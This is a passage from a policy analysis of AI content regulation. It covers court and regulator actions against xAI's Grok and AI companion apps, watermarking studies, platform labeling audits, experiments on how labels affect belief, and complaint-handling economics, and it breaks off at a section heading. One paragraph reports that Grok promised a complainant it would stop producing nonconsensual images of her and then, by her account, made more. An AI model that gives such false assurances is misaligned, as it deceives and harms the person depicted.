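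xAI had already announced its own restrictions, but the judge was not convinced that they went far enough, according to The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images*. The order bars X from offering Grok's functions on its platform while users can still exploit them to make illegal images. It also requires both companies to tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes. Few complainants ever receive such an explanation.

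Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban on undressing Dutch residents applies worldwide in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. The penalty is €100,000 a day up to a limit of €10 million, so it stops growing after at most 100 days of noncompliance. Fontana and colleagues finished collecting posts the day after the ruling, so their figures cannot show whether the ruling had any effect.

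### Legal notices to companion services

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices to four companies that offer AI companions, which are chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners. The notices required the companies to describe how they protected children but did not order them to change anything. The table uses the answers in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. The report counts are worldwide totals for July to September 2025 and include only reports that the company confirmed as breaches of its rules on pornography, child sexual exploitation or self-harm.

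| Service | Confirmed reports | Trust and safety staff | Changes made or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 5,333 | 37 | Age checks; no open-ended chat for under-18s in Australia |
| Chai | 540 | 6.5 | No free access in Australia; redirection of some harmful prompts; a better reporting system |
| Chub AI | 47 | 0 | Withdrawal from Australia |
| Nomi | 4 | 0 | Age checks; better detection of abuse and self-harm material |

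The low totals do not show that the products are safe. Chub AI's terms of service did not mention pornography or prohibit the promotion of self-harm, so neither could count as a breach of them. All 47 of its reports came from trusted flaggers, which are organizations with recognized expertise, rather than from ordinary users. Nomi had seven employees, none assigned specifically to safety.

Character.AI and Chai told eSafety that they responded to user reports of prohibited images by removing the material and banning the account. They attributed changes to their systems, such as retraining the software that detects harmful content, to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. A service can therefore handle complaints properly and still learn what to fix mainly from its own tests.

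All four companies had made or promised changes by the time eSafety published its findings, but the notices may not have caused every change. Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October, two weeks before it received its notice, although eSafety links the decision to its earlier contact with the company. Before the block, Chub AI had told Australians that the law restricted some content and that they should "use a VPN", software that hides a user's location. Chai reported that it had ended free access as of 8 March 2026. Most of Australia's new codes on age-restricted material took effect the next day. These codes impose actual duties, so they are at least as likely to have prompted Chai's change as eSafety's notice, a request for information made five months earlier.

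### Which kind of pressure worked

Complaints from individuals had the least visible effect. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said she told Grok she did not consent to images of herself. Grok replied that it would stop producing them, and then, by her account, it made more. A chatbot's reply in one conversation does not control its output in the next, but a complainant could easily mistake it for a company decision. St. Clair sued on 15 January, after both restrictions, so her lawsuit cannot have caused them.

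Individuals do better when they have a credible legal claim. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation and got it to block the false statements about him. That protected only him, while the organizations that sued in Amsterdam won an order covering everyone who lives in the Netherlands. A group can also gather evidence from many victims and pay for lawyers that few victims could afford alone.

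Publicity quickly led to refusals by Grok in May 2025, but those refusals did not carry over to the new tool. Regulators' demands came shortly before both of the January restrictions, and the threat of losing access to a country may have mattered most. Malaysia lifted its block after X added safety measures, and the Philippines agreed to restore access after the developer pledged to remove the image-manipulation tools. Both governments could withhold access until the company changed the product. However, the measures Malaysia accepted may have been ones that xAI had already announced for other reasons.

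These cases support only a rough ranking. They are well known because something went badly wrong and the company resisted. Outsiders may never hear about a fault that a provider quietly fixes after a few ordinary complaints, so the cases probably understate what individual complaints achieve. They probably also overstate what regulators achieve, because regulators often step in when a company is already under pressure from the press, politicians and lawyers. Much of the evidence also concerns xAI, whose chatbot complied with requests that its three main rivals refused.

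A stronger comparison would hold the harm constant and vary only who complains, much as the audit of X used comparable images and varied the reporting form. Researchers could report matched sets of harmful outputs to several AI providers, some as ordinary users and others through a lawyer or a regulator, then repeat the prompts to see which still produced harmful outputs.

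## Whether AI providers mark their output when the law requires it

Most large companies that run their own image generators were already marking images in 2025, before the EU or California required it. Most smaller apps were not, and nobody appears to have tested those apps again since the requirements took effect. The clearest changes in 2026 were at the largest companies, several of which opened detectors to the public or announced watermarks for text.

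### Fifty image generators before the EU duty

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 image generators more than a year before EU law began requiring AI providers to mark their output. Ten belonged to companies that used their own models and offered free images in Europe. Another 30 came from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store. The last ten were popular models and apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

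The researchers saved at least two images from each system. One prompt was "A PhD student", and the other asked for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second prompt, they asked for a fake photograph of a flood in Maastricht. They then searched the files for metadata and watermarks and read each provider's documentation and any public code.

| Kind of system | Tested | Hidden mark | Visible label on every image | Visible label the user can avoid |
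|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Another company's model, used through an API | 15 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Undisclosed model under the app's own brand | 15 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 19 (38%) | 4 (8%) | 5 (10%) |

Rijsbosch and colleagues call the watermarking in 19 of the 50 systems (38%) "adequate", but their standard was generous. A system passed if they found any hidden mark or if its documentation described one. Five of the 19 systems marked only some of their images, and six relied on ordinary metadata alone. Only three of the 50 had an invisible watermark without such gaps. The researchers doubt that most of the methods they found would meet the AI Act's requirement for robust marking.

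The figure for deepfake labeling differs between versions of the study. The version with the full results for each system gives 8%. An October 2025 revision, *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice*, gives 18% and states that the results are unchanged. The journal version, *Missing the Mark* (2026), also gives 18%. The lower figure probably counts only the four systems that put a label on every image, while the higher one probably adds the five whose users could remove the label by ticking a box or paying.

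The EU's labeling duty falls on deployers, so neither labeling figure measures how many providers would have broken the law. Rijsbosch and colleagues treat the company behind an app as its deployer as well as its provider, and they count only labels inside the picture.

The 38% is a share of systems, not images, so an obscure app counts as much as ChatGPT. Because the biggest companies were the most likely to mark their output, the share of AI images with a mark was probably higher. The researchers may also have missed marks that companies kept secret, and may have lost some metadata when an app had no download button.

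### What the largest companies changed

Marking was much rarer for text than for images. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) covered seven leading AI companies in July 2025 and found that only Google watermarked text. OpenAI had developed a method but not released it. According to the institute's November update, OpenAI was concerned that people could defeat the watermark by altering a whole text, and that the watermark would stigmatize non-native English speakers.

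Anthropic had no text watermark in either 2025 review, but in August 2026 it announced one for future Claude models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic, alongside several other large providers, made the change to comply with the AI Act. The watermark slightly influences which words the model chooses, adds no hidden characters and does not identify the user. The announcement is the most direct evidence that a marking law changed a provider's plans, because Anthropic gave the law as its reason for adding a watermark. The announcement does not show how well the watermark works.

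Detectors also became easier to use. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, describes the tools companies had opened to the public by the end of the summer.

| Company | In 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Watermarked images and text, but limited access to its detector | Anyone can check images and video through its Gemini chatbot |
| OpenAI | Added metadata to images | Also adds SynthID, Google's watermark, and has a public detector for images and audio |
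| Meta | Watermarked images, but restricted detection | Has a public detector for images, audio and video |
| Anthropic | No text watermark found | Has announced one for future models |

The laws probably don't explain all of this. Google began widening access to its detector in late 2025, and Meta called AI transparency a priority for the US midterm elections. Still, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok all launched public detectors in the year that California began to require them.

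The new tools have significant gaps. OpenAI's detector cannot check video, and it can recognize images made before the company added watermarks only if their metadata has survived. In July, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some cropped versions of Meta's own images. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. People often crop pictures before sharing them, so a detector that fails on cropped images will miss many of those that matter most.

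### Thirteen providers after 2 August

Indicator and the digital rights group WITNESS checked 13 providers soon after California began requiring them to mark their output. They chose companies whose traffic exceeded the law's threshold of one million monthly users: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, xAI, Midjourney, Mistral, TikTok, the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. Some had publicly committed to watermarking only once the California and EU laws took effect.

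Seven of the 13 companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests, and only one of the six available detectors recognized every image from its own company's generator.

Counting a detector as failed if it misses a single image is a strict test. A detector that recognizes 95% of images would still have an 87% chance of missing at least one in a set of 40. The result doesn't show whether the typical detector misses 5% of images or half of them.

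A company without a detector may still mark its images. Seven of the 13 companies (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, xAI, Midjourney and Mistral) also appear in the study of 50 generators, and all seven used a hidden mark in 2025. Large providers therefore seem to lag more in offering a public detector than in marking their images.

The absence of the seven detectors appeared to break California's law as it then stood. Whether it also broke EU law was less clear until 2 December, when the grace period for systems already on sale ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). As of early December, no one appears to have published a test of providers since that date.

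### Who signed the EU code

Indicator counted 82 signatories to the marking and detection section of the EU's code of practice. By 18 November there were 103, according to the European Commission's list (2026). The Commission explains that a company that does not sign has to show each national authority that its own methods are adequate.

Which companies signed is a better guide to how much AI output will carry a mark than how many signed. Suppliers of marking technology can sign, and so can organizations hardly known for AI, such as Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council.

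Six of the 13 providers that Indicator tested are on the list of signatories: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The seven that have not signed are Adobe, xAI, Midjourney, TikTok, ElevenLabs, Suno and HeyGen. Only Google and OpenAI have signed among the ten companies in the 2025 study that used their own image models.

Whether a company has signed the code does not show whether it marks images. Adobe, xAI and Midjourney were marking images in 2025 but have not signed, while Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed but were marking images before the code existed. Signatures may be more informative about text and detectors, where signing commits companies to things that most of them were not doing before.

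### California's rewritten law

California has not publicly enforced its AI Transparency Act, as far as news reports show. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue under the act, Gonzalez wrote in Compliance Week, but users cannot, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). Josh Becker, the state senator behind the law, said enforcement would be key to its effectiveness, Local News Matters reported.

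The attorney general's ongoing investigation of OpenAI concerns an incident involving Hugging Face, not marking or detectors, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

The state then changed the law less than two months after it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes SB 1000, in force since 30 September. SB 1000 removes the threshold of one million users, so the small apps that rarely marked images in 2025 now have the same duty as OpenAI. Providers must still include the hidden mark but no longer have to offer users a visible label. The bill also replaces the detector with a "disclosure verification tool", which another organization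 can supply.

That last change complicates any comparison with Indicator's results. C2PA, an industry group that sets a standard for signed metadata, runs a free public checker for files that follow the standard. A provider that had no detector in August might now comply by directing users to a suitable outside tool. A second test that counted such tools could therefore show a large improvement even if no company had built a new detector.

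Under the original version of the law, a provider that had no detector from 2 August to 29 September would owe $295,000, at $5,000 a day. That may matter to a small app, but it is trivial for Google or Meta unless a court counts each image or user as a separate violation.

### China's first ten months

China has had a binding labeling rule the longest. It has required labels on some synthetic audio and video since January 2020, and much broader measures took effect in September 2025. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, reviews nearly ten months under the new measures and finds that providers label their output, but in ways that suit their business.

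Three ByteDance services handle visible marks differently. Dramart, which makes short videos, explains the legal rules to users who ask for a copy without a visible mark. Dreamina puts visible marks on free users' images and videos and removes them for paying subscribers. Seedance 2.0, a video generator for customers outside China, leaves out the visible mark by default, but people in China can reach it through a VPN and post its videos on Chinese platforms.

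Dreamina's practice can be legal because the measures allow copies without a visible label as long as the hidden metadata remains. Several apps in the 2025 study also charged users to remove a visible mark, so the law did not create this business model.

Users who don't want to pay have other options. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible marks, and free tools on the code-sharing site GitHub do the same. Some AI companies have "watermark removal" features that work on the marks they add themselves. Changing the download method can also produce an unmarked copy, and converting a file to another format can remove the metadata.

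Once the metadata is gone, Chinese platforms have to look for other signs of AI. According to figures Qian cites, commercial detectors scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but 55% on real images that AI had partly altered. In February 2026, a researcher for the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabeled AI videos on Rednote, a social media platform. In early June, after another enforcement campaign had begun, Qian still found many on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels.

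One campaign by China's internet regulator removed 960,000 items in two months, some of them for reasons other than missing labels. That is less than 1% of the number of videos people in China upload in a single day, which is more than 130 million. The comparison suggests that a campaign can punish some violations but cannot check most of what people post. The share of violations the regulator caught is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the uploaded videos are AI-generated.

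Platforms also flag human work as AI. Writers on Rednote and Weibo have complained that posts they wrote themselves using popular templates received AI warnings. Digital artists have livestreamed themselves drawing to prove they didn't use AI. If 8 million of Rednote's 9 million daily posts were human work, software that wrongly flagged even 1% of those would mislabel 80,000 posts a day.

Some platforms do more than the state requires. From January to April 2026, Rednote dealt with over a million cases of AI-related misconduct, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI. Qian attributes this to Rednote's business, which depends on users believing they are talking to other people. A platform that earns money from traffic alone may have little reason to remove synthetic posts.

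China sets detailed technical standards for labels but no binding standard for how many unlabeled items a platform must catch. Qian concludes that regulators tolerate some noncompliance and use repeated campaigns to keep it within limits. Her review relies on examples and her own searches. It is good evidence that evasion and wrongful flags persist under a strict law, but it has no random sample and no measurements from before September 2025, so it can't show how much labeling increased.

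### Why a provider might want to mark, or not

A hidden mark can be useful to the company that adds it. Models tend to get worse when trained on AI output, and a mark helps a company filter its own images out of the data it collects. A company that also runs a social network or search engine can use marks to control synthetic material there. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that many of the companies that marked images in 2025 ran such services, including Google, Microsoft and X.

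None of these benefits requires a detector that the public can use. A public detector costs money to run and exposes the company's mistakes, and people trying to remove a watermark can use it to check whether they have succeeded. This may be why Google and Meta marked images for some time while restricting access to their detectors. A legal duty is therefore likely to make more difference to public detectors than to hidden marks on images.

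A visible mark with the provider's logo is free advertising. But customers often want a clean picture for an advertisement or a client, and Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. A company that marks only free images can use the mark as advertising and also charge customers to remove it. If an app has a million free users and 2% of them pay $10 a month to remove the logo, the company earns $200,000 a month. It would lose that income if the law made visible marks permanent, but not if the law required only hidden marks.

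The 2025 study fits this account. Eight of the ten companies with their own models used hidden marks, but only two put a visible label on every image. Rijsbosch and colleagues think companies avoided visible labels because of their effect on users, not because of cost or technical difficulty. A company that labels everything also risks losing customers to a competitor that ignores the law, and only 3 of the 40 systems the researchers chose from search results and the App Store listed a provider in the EU.

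Critics of Anthropic's plan raised a different objection to text watermarks, arguing that any influence on a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had discussed a threshold of about 150 words with major providers.

### Models that anyone can download

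Marking is hardest to enforce on open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Many generators add the mark in a separate step after making the picture, so someone running the model themselves can skip that step.

The 2025 study shows that watermarks are easily lost when people use a developer's models through other companies' tools or apps. Stability AI's website, DreamStudio, added an invisible watermark to its images, but the researchers found no mark when they used two of the company's models through the standard tool on Hugging Face. They also found none on many apps that used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, another developer, although both companies had built watermarks into some of their models.

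The AI Act's marking duty covers open-source systems, but it applies to the finished system, such as an app or website, not to the model inside it. When people use a model through a page on Hugging Face, the responsible party could be the developer who uploaded the model or Hugging Face, which supplies the page.

Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest putting the duty on model developers, because a few of them supply many apps. A developer can build the watermark into the model's image generation, so that users would have to work to remove it rather than just leave it out. Black Forest Labs has signed the EU code, but Stability AI was not on the November list. Like a complaint, such a rule could not affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

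California's SB 1000 is narrower. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has altered its system so that it no longer complies, the provider has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report back. If it doesn't, the provider must tell the attorney general. But providers have no duty to look for such changes, and an anonymous person who downloads a model and removes its watermark is unlikely to receive a notice.

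## Whether labels reach viewers and reduce harm

Few people run the pictures in their feeds through a detector, so a hidden mark helps them mostly when a platform reads it and displays a label. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found in *Drowning in AI Slop* that four large platforms labeled 61% of the AI files the team uploaded, but only 33% of the realistic fakes the team found in other people's posts on subjects such as war and politicians. In experiments, labels somewhat reduce people's belief in fake pictures, but many harms of AI output do not depend on anyone believing it.

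### Where the signal gets lost

Even if the generator had marked the fake picture of the pharmacist in handcuffs, and the person who made the picture uploaded the original file rather than a screenshot, the platform would still have to look for that kind of mark. Platforms look for different kinds. In March 2026, according to the press standards body IPTC, Instagram seemed to check for the simple tag that Meta's generator writes but not for C2PA's signed metadata, which Google and OpenAI use. LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest checked for both but missed Google's more complex version of C2PA.

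A platform may also detect a mark without telling viewers. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes used the data only for internal purposes. Some labels are hard to find, too. In the September audit, 40% of Instagram's labels and 18% of YouTube's appeared only in a post's description, one or two clicks away.

Uploading a picture can also remove the mark from later copies. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own test posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's detectors could still find. TikTok consistently added metadata recording its own label, but the other platforms mostly did not. So if someone saved the pharmacist's picture from X and posted it on TikTok, TikTok might find no metadata.

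Viewers can also miss a visible label. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed each participant only one post, yet some said they had not noticed the label at first. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, paired a news article with either a real photograph or an AI image. Their 2,870 UK participants were poor at recalling where the image came from.

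### Four platforms in September 2026

For the upload test, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten AI tools to make 17 pictures and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files had a machine-readable mark. On 21 September, they posted the files from empty accounts and checked for labels a day later. The table gives the number of labeled uploads out of the number tested.

| Generator | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube | Total |
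|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 6 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| CapCut | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 7 |
| Meta AI | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | – | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | – | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 4 of 7 |
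| Adobe | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 7 |
| Luma | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 7 |
| Kling AI | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 7 |
| All | 14 of 17 (82%) | 10 of 17 (59%) | 7 of 17 (41%) | 5 of 8 (63%) | 36 of 59 (61%) |

Platforms did not always label files that carried a mark in a format they support. Under its published policy, TikTok reads C2PA metadata, but it did not label the two OpenAI files or the Runway file, all of which contained that metadata. Luma's files had only a visible watermark, but Instagram and YouTube each labeled one. YouTube may have used the detection system it introduced in May 2026. Seven of the 36 labels, six of them on Instagram, seem to have appeared only in the description. Leaving those out lowers the labeled share to 49%.

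The researchers also collected 10,722 posts in late August by searching the four platforms for 20 keywords. Three of them examined a random sample of 500 and found 75 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or altered content that a viewer could take for genuine. Of these, 43 came from searches on risky subjects, and 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is about 19% to 49%. Individual platforms labeled 20% to 50% of the AI content on risky subjects, but the sample had too few posts to rank the platforms. The deepfakes with a public view count had a median of 160,000 views.

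The true rate is also uncertain because the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes. Even after long study, they could not identify five labeled posts as AI. The sample was also missing posts that a platform had already deleted.

The gap between 61% and 33% is still plausible, because the researchers left the marks in their test files intact, while people who post fakes may often remove them. Platforms labeled AI posts much more often when the researchers had found them through keywords such as "madewithai", and people who advertise their use of AI have little reason to remove a mark.

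### Whether platforms are getting better at labeling

Indicator ran a similar test in October 2025. It published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labeled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labeled 67%. Every platform improved except Instagram, which labeled 15 of 105 images. Part of the improvement came about because Google had begun to add C2PA metadata more consistently.

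These audits and the September one do not show a rise from 33% to 61%, because the September test left out LinkedIn and Pinterest, added X and used seven more generators. A fairer comparison uses only the platforms and generators in both 2026 tests.

| Platform | March 2026 | September 2026, same three companies' tools |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 5 of 5 |
| TikTok | About a third | 3 of 5 |
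| YouTube | About half | 1 of 2 |

Instagram almost certainly improved. If it still labeled 14% of such files, the chance of it labeling all five uploads would be less than one in 10,000. However, one account posted all five, so Instagram may not have treated them independently. TikTok's result could easily be due to chance, since a platform that labels a third of files would label three or more out of five about 21% of the time. YouTube may have become worse at labeling OpenAI's output. It labeled all of it in March, according to IPTC, but missed the one OpenAI video in September.

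Labeling of intact, marked files has therefore probably improved since 2025, by an unknown amount. There is less evidence of improvement for posts by ordinary users. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics in which about half of the AI posts on TikTok, and under a quarter of those on Instagram, had a label. Those figures include hashtags that creators added themselves, and the posts covered different subjects.

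### How many views come with a label that people notice

If generators mark 80% of their output, platforms label 61% of what is marked and half of viewers notice the label, then 24% of views are informed:

0.80 × 0.61 × 0.50 = 0.244

The 61% comes from the upload test, and the other two figures are assumptions. The table changes one step at a time.

| Situation | Calculation | Informed views |
|---|---|---|
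| As above | 0.80 × 0.61 × 0.50 | 24% |
| Every generator marks its output | 1.00 × 0.61 × 0.50 | 31% |
| Platforms label everything that is marked | 0.80 × 1.00 × 0.50 | 40% |
| Every viewer notices the label | 0.80 × 0.61 × 1.00 | 49% |
| Half of the files lose their mark before upload | 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.61 × 0.50 | 12% |
| Deepfakes on risky subjects | 0.33 × 0.50 | 16% |

The last row needs only two figures because the 33% already reflects every loss before the label appears. The calculation assumes that labeled and unlabeled posts are viewed equally often. On these figures, a law that applies only to generators can add at most about 6 percentage points, while a more prominent label could add up to 24. Since the largest companies already mark most images, a forecaster should pay more attention to what a law requires of platforms.

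### What a label does to belief and sharing

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with a misleading AI image that had circulated online, with either no label or one of several labels. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, which would put the average person who saw the label at about the 44th percentile of belief among people who did not. A "manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations. In the second experiment, a label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the image could mislead reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

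The plain "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post. The estimated reductions were 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Labels that warned of manipulation or falsehood reduced willingness to share in the first experiment, but platforms more often use the plain label.

A label can also make people doubt things that are true. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels on AI images reduced people's belief in the posts and their willingness to share them, even when the posts' claims were correct. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that an AI label made correct science posts less credible and false ones more credible.

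Labeling a written argument as AI-generated may not change how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model wrote the message, some read that a human expert wrote it, and some saw no author.

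The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval about −1.7 to +2.0), even though about 95% of the people who saw the label believed it. The word "expert" may have made the label less off-putting, and few participants would have had firm views on these policies. Still, the result makes sense because a reader can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas the persuasiveness of a photograph of an arrest depends on whether the arrest took place.

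### More trust in pictures without a label

When some pictures have a label, viewers may assume that the rest are real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in April 2025 with 877 Instagram users in Germany (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*). Each person saw six posts with AI images and six with real news photographs, and judged whether the events had happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label.

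A label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. Unlabeled images were rated about 0.02 more authentic in the groups that saw labels. This increase was clear only for real photographs, where more trust is welcome. For unlabeled AI images, it was 0.011 and could have been due to chance.

These figures give a rough estimate of the share of fakes platforms must label before labeling does more good than harm. If belief in unlabeled fakes rises by 0.019, the average for all unlabeled images, and belief in labeled fakes falls by 0.091, the break-even point is 17%. If belief in unlabeled fakes rises by only 0.011, it is 11%. The 33% in the September audit is above both, so labels probably still reduce belief in deepfakes overall. A platform that labeled only 10% of fakes might increase it. However, people in the experiment saw a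 label on every fourth post, and belief in unlabeled fakes may rise less in a feed where labels are rarer.

The overall reduction in belief is small. If 40% of viewers would believe an unlabeled deepfake, and labels appear on 33% of deepfakes and reduce belief by 0.14 to 0.27 standard deviations, then on average about 37% to 38% of viewers would still believe a deepfake. This estimate already accounts for people who overlook labels, because the experiments included them, but a busy feed probably distracts viewers more than a survey does.

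### Which harms a label can address

| Harm | Does it depend on deception? | What a noticed label can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news picture | Yes | Reduce belief somewhat |
| Fraud with a cloned voice or fake invoice | Yes | Little, if it arrives by phone or private message |
| Fake video that disgraces a politician | Partly | Reduce belief, but not all of the damage |
| AI-written political argument | Mostly not | No measurable effect so far |
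| Sexual image of a real person | No | Almost nothing |
| Self-harm advice from a chatbot | No | Almost nothing |

Labels do little to protect some victims, because the harm occurs even when people know the content comes from AI. Viewers could tell that AI had made the sexualized images in Grok's public replies, and the women in them were still humiliated. Similarly, a teenager who asks a chatbot about suicide already knows that the answer comes from AI.

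A deepfake can keep damaging a person's reputation after viewers stop believing it. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, found that fake videos still influenced people who had been warned. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to think the footage was real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded within a week.

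### Why creators hide their use of AI

Labels can also reduce engagement with creators' posts. Carney and colleagues analyzed TikTok posts from after the platform introduced its disclosure policy and ran eight experiments. Disclosure lowered engagement mainly by making people feel less connected to the creator, in part because they assumed the creator had made less effort. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* reports a 7% to 8% drop in likes and says the TikTok data covered more than 1.1 million posts. In a separate study, Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports a larger effect for emotional posts than for informative ones.

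AI labels may be less of a risk for advertisers, since viewers probably don't expect a personal connection with an advertisement. TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* reports no loss of performance in a test of four kinds of label on video advertisements.

Suppose a creator's post would get 1,000 likes without a label and 925 with one, so a creator who discloses the use of AI loses 75 likes. If the creator doesn't disclose it and the platform adds a label 61% of the time, the expected loss is 46 likes. At a 33% detection rate, it is 25. Hiding is the better choice unless the platform also punishes creators it catches. To make disclosure worthwhile, that punishment would have to take away another 48 likes at the higher detection rate and 152 at the lower one. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), an economic study of disclosure policies, also treats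 disclosure as a strategic choice that affects what a creator earns.

Platforms rely heavily on creators to label AI content honestly. On Instagram and TikTok, creators added about 40% of the labels in the September audit. Yet X does not explicitly require creators to label AI content, and Instagram's rule does not cover still images. Voluntary labels will tend to appear on the posts that need them least, because a swindler whose fake video works only if people believe it has far more to lose by disclosing than a travel influencer, who may accept 75 fewer likes to follow the rules.

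## Whether mandates raise spending on safety

Labels barely affect some harms, such as self-harm advice. Reducing those harms depends largely on how much companies invest in safety, which is separate from the cost of handling complaints. Experience with copyright notices suggests that a complaint mandate reliably creates work for complaint staff, but that companies add prevention mainly when they can afford it and face a serious legal or commercial threat.

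### When complaints make prevention worth paying for

Prevention saves a company money if it costs less than the complaints it avoids. Let *P* be the yearly cost of prevention, *N* the number of complaints a year without it, and *s* the share it would avoid. Each complaint costs *h* to handle and *l* in expected legal costs. Prevention then pays for itself when

*P* < *sN*(*h* + *l*)

The table applies this to a filter that costs $300,000 a year and would halve the number of complaints.

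| Cost of each complaint | Saving per complaint without the filter | Complaints a year needed to justify the filter |
|---|---|---|
| $2 for a review | $1 | 300,000 |
| $2 for a review and $20 in expected legal costs | $11 | About 27,000 |
| $0.05 for a template reply | $0.025 | 12 million |

A provider that reviews 120,000 complaints a week would save far more than the filter costs, but a start-up with 5,000 a year would lose money on it even with the legal costs included. Compliance theater also weakens the link between complaints and safety investment, because a company that answers every complaint with a template has little financial reason to prevent them. The formula leaves out reputation and lost customers, which can matter more than either cost.

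### Three kinds of company under copyright law

Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 29 online services about how they handle copyright notices, and sorted them into three groups.

| Group | Typical volume | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| "DMCA Classic" | Dozens or hundreds of notices a year | Staff read each notice |
| "DMCA Auto" | Tens of thousands of notices a year, sometimes millions | Software processes most notices, and people see only a few |
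| "DMCA Plus" | Usually high, or the company fears it will be | Filters check uploads, or copyright owners can delete files directly |

Twenty of the 29 services used neither automation nor filters. Most of the services had one to three full-time staff handling notices, and the largest team had 30. The sample was not random, but it included some very large services that still reviewed notices by hand.

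Automation makes complaints cheaper to handle but does not prevent infringement. Of the measures in the table, only filters prevent it, and US copyright law does not require them. One company received fewer than ten notices a month around 2009 and more than a million removal requests a month a few years later. Urban and colleagues suggest that companies under this kind of pressure may tend to move from automation to filters, though nine companies are too few to establish a trend. Among other things, the companies wanted to avoid lawsuits and regain some control over disputes on their services.

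An AI provider could use a language model to sort and answer a million complaints without changing its image generator.

### Why YouTube built Content ID

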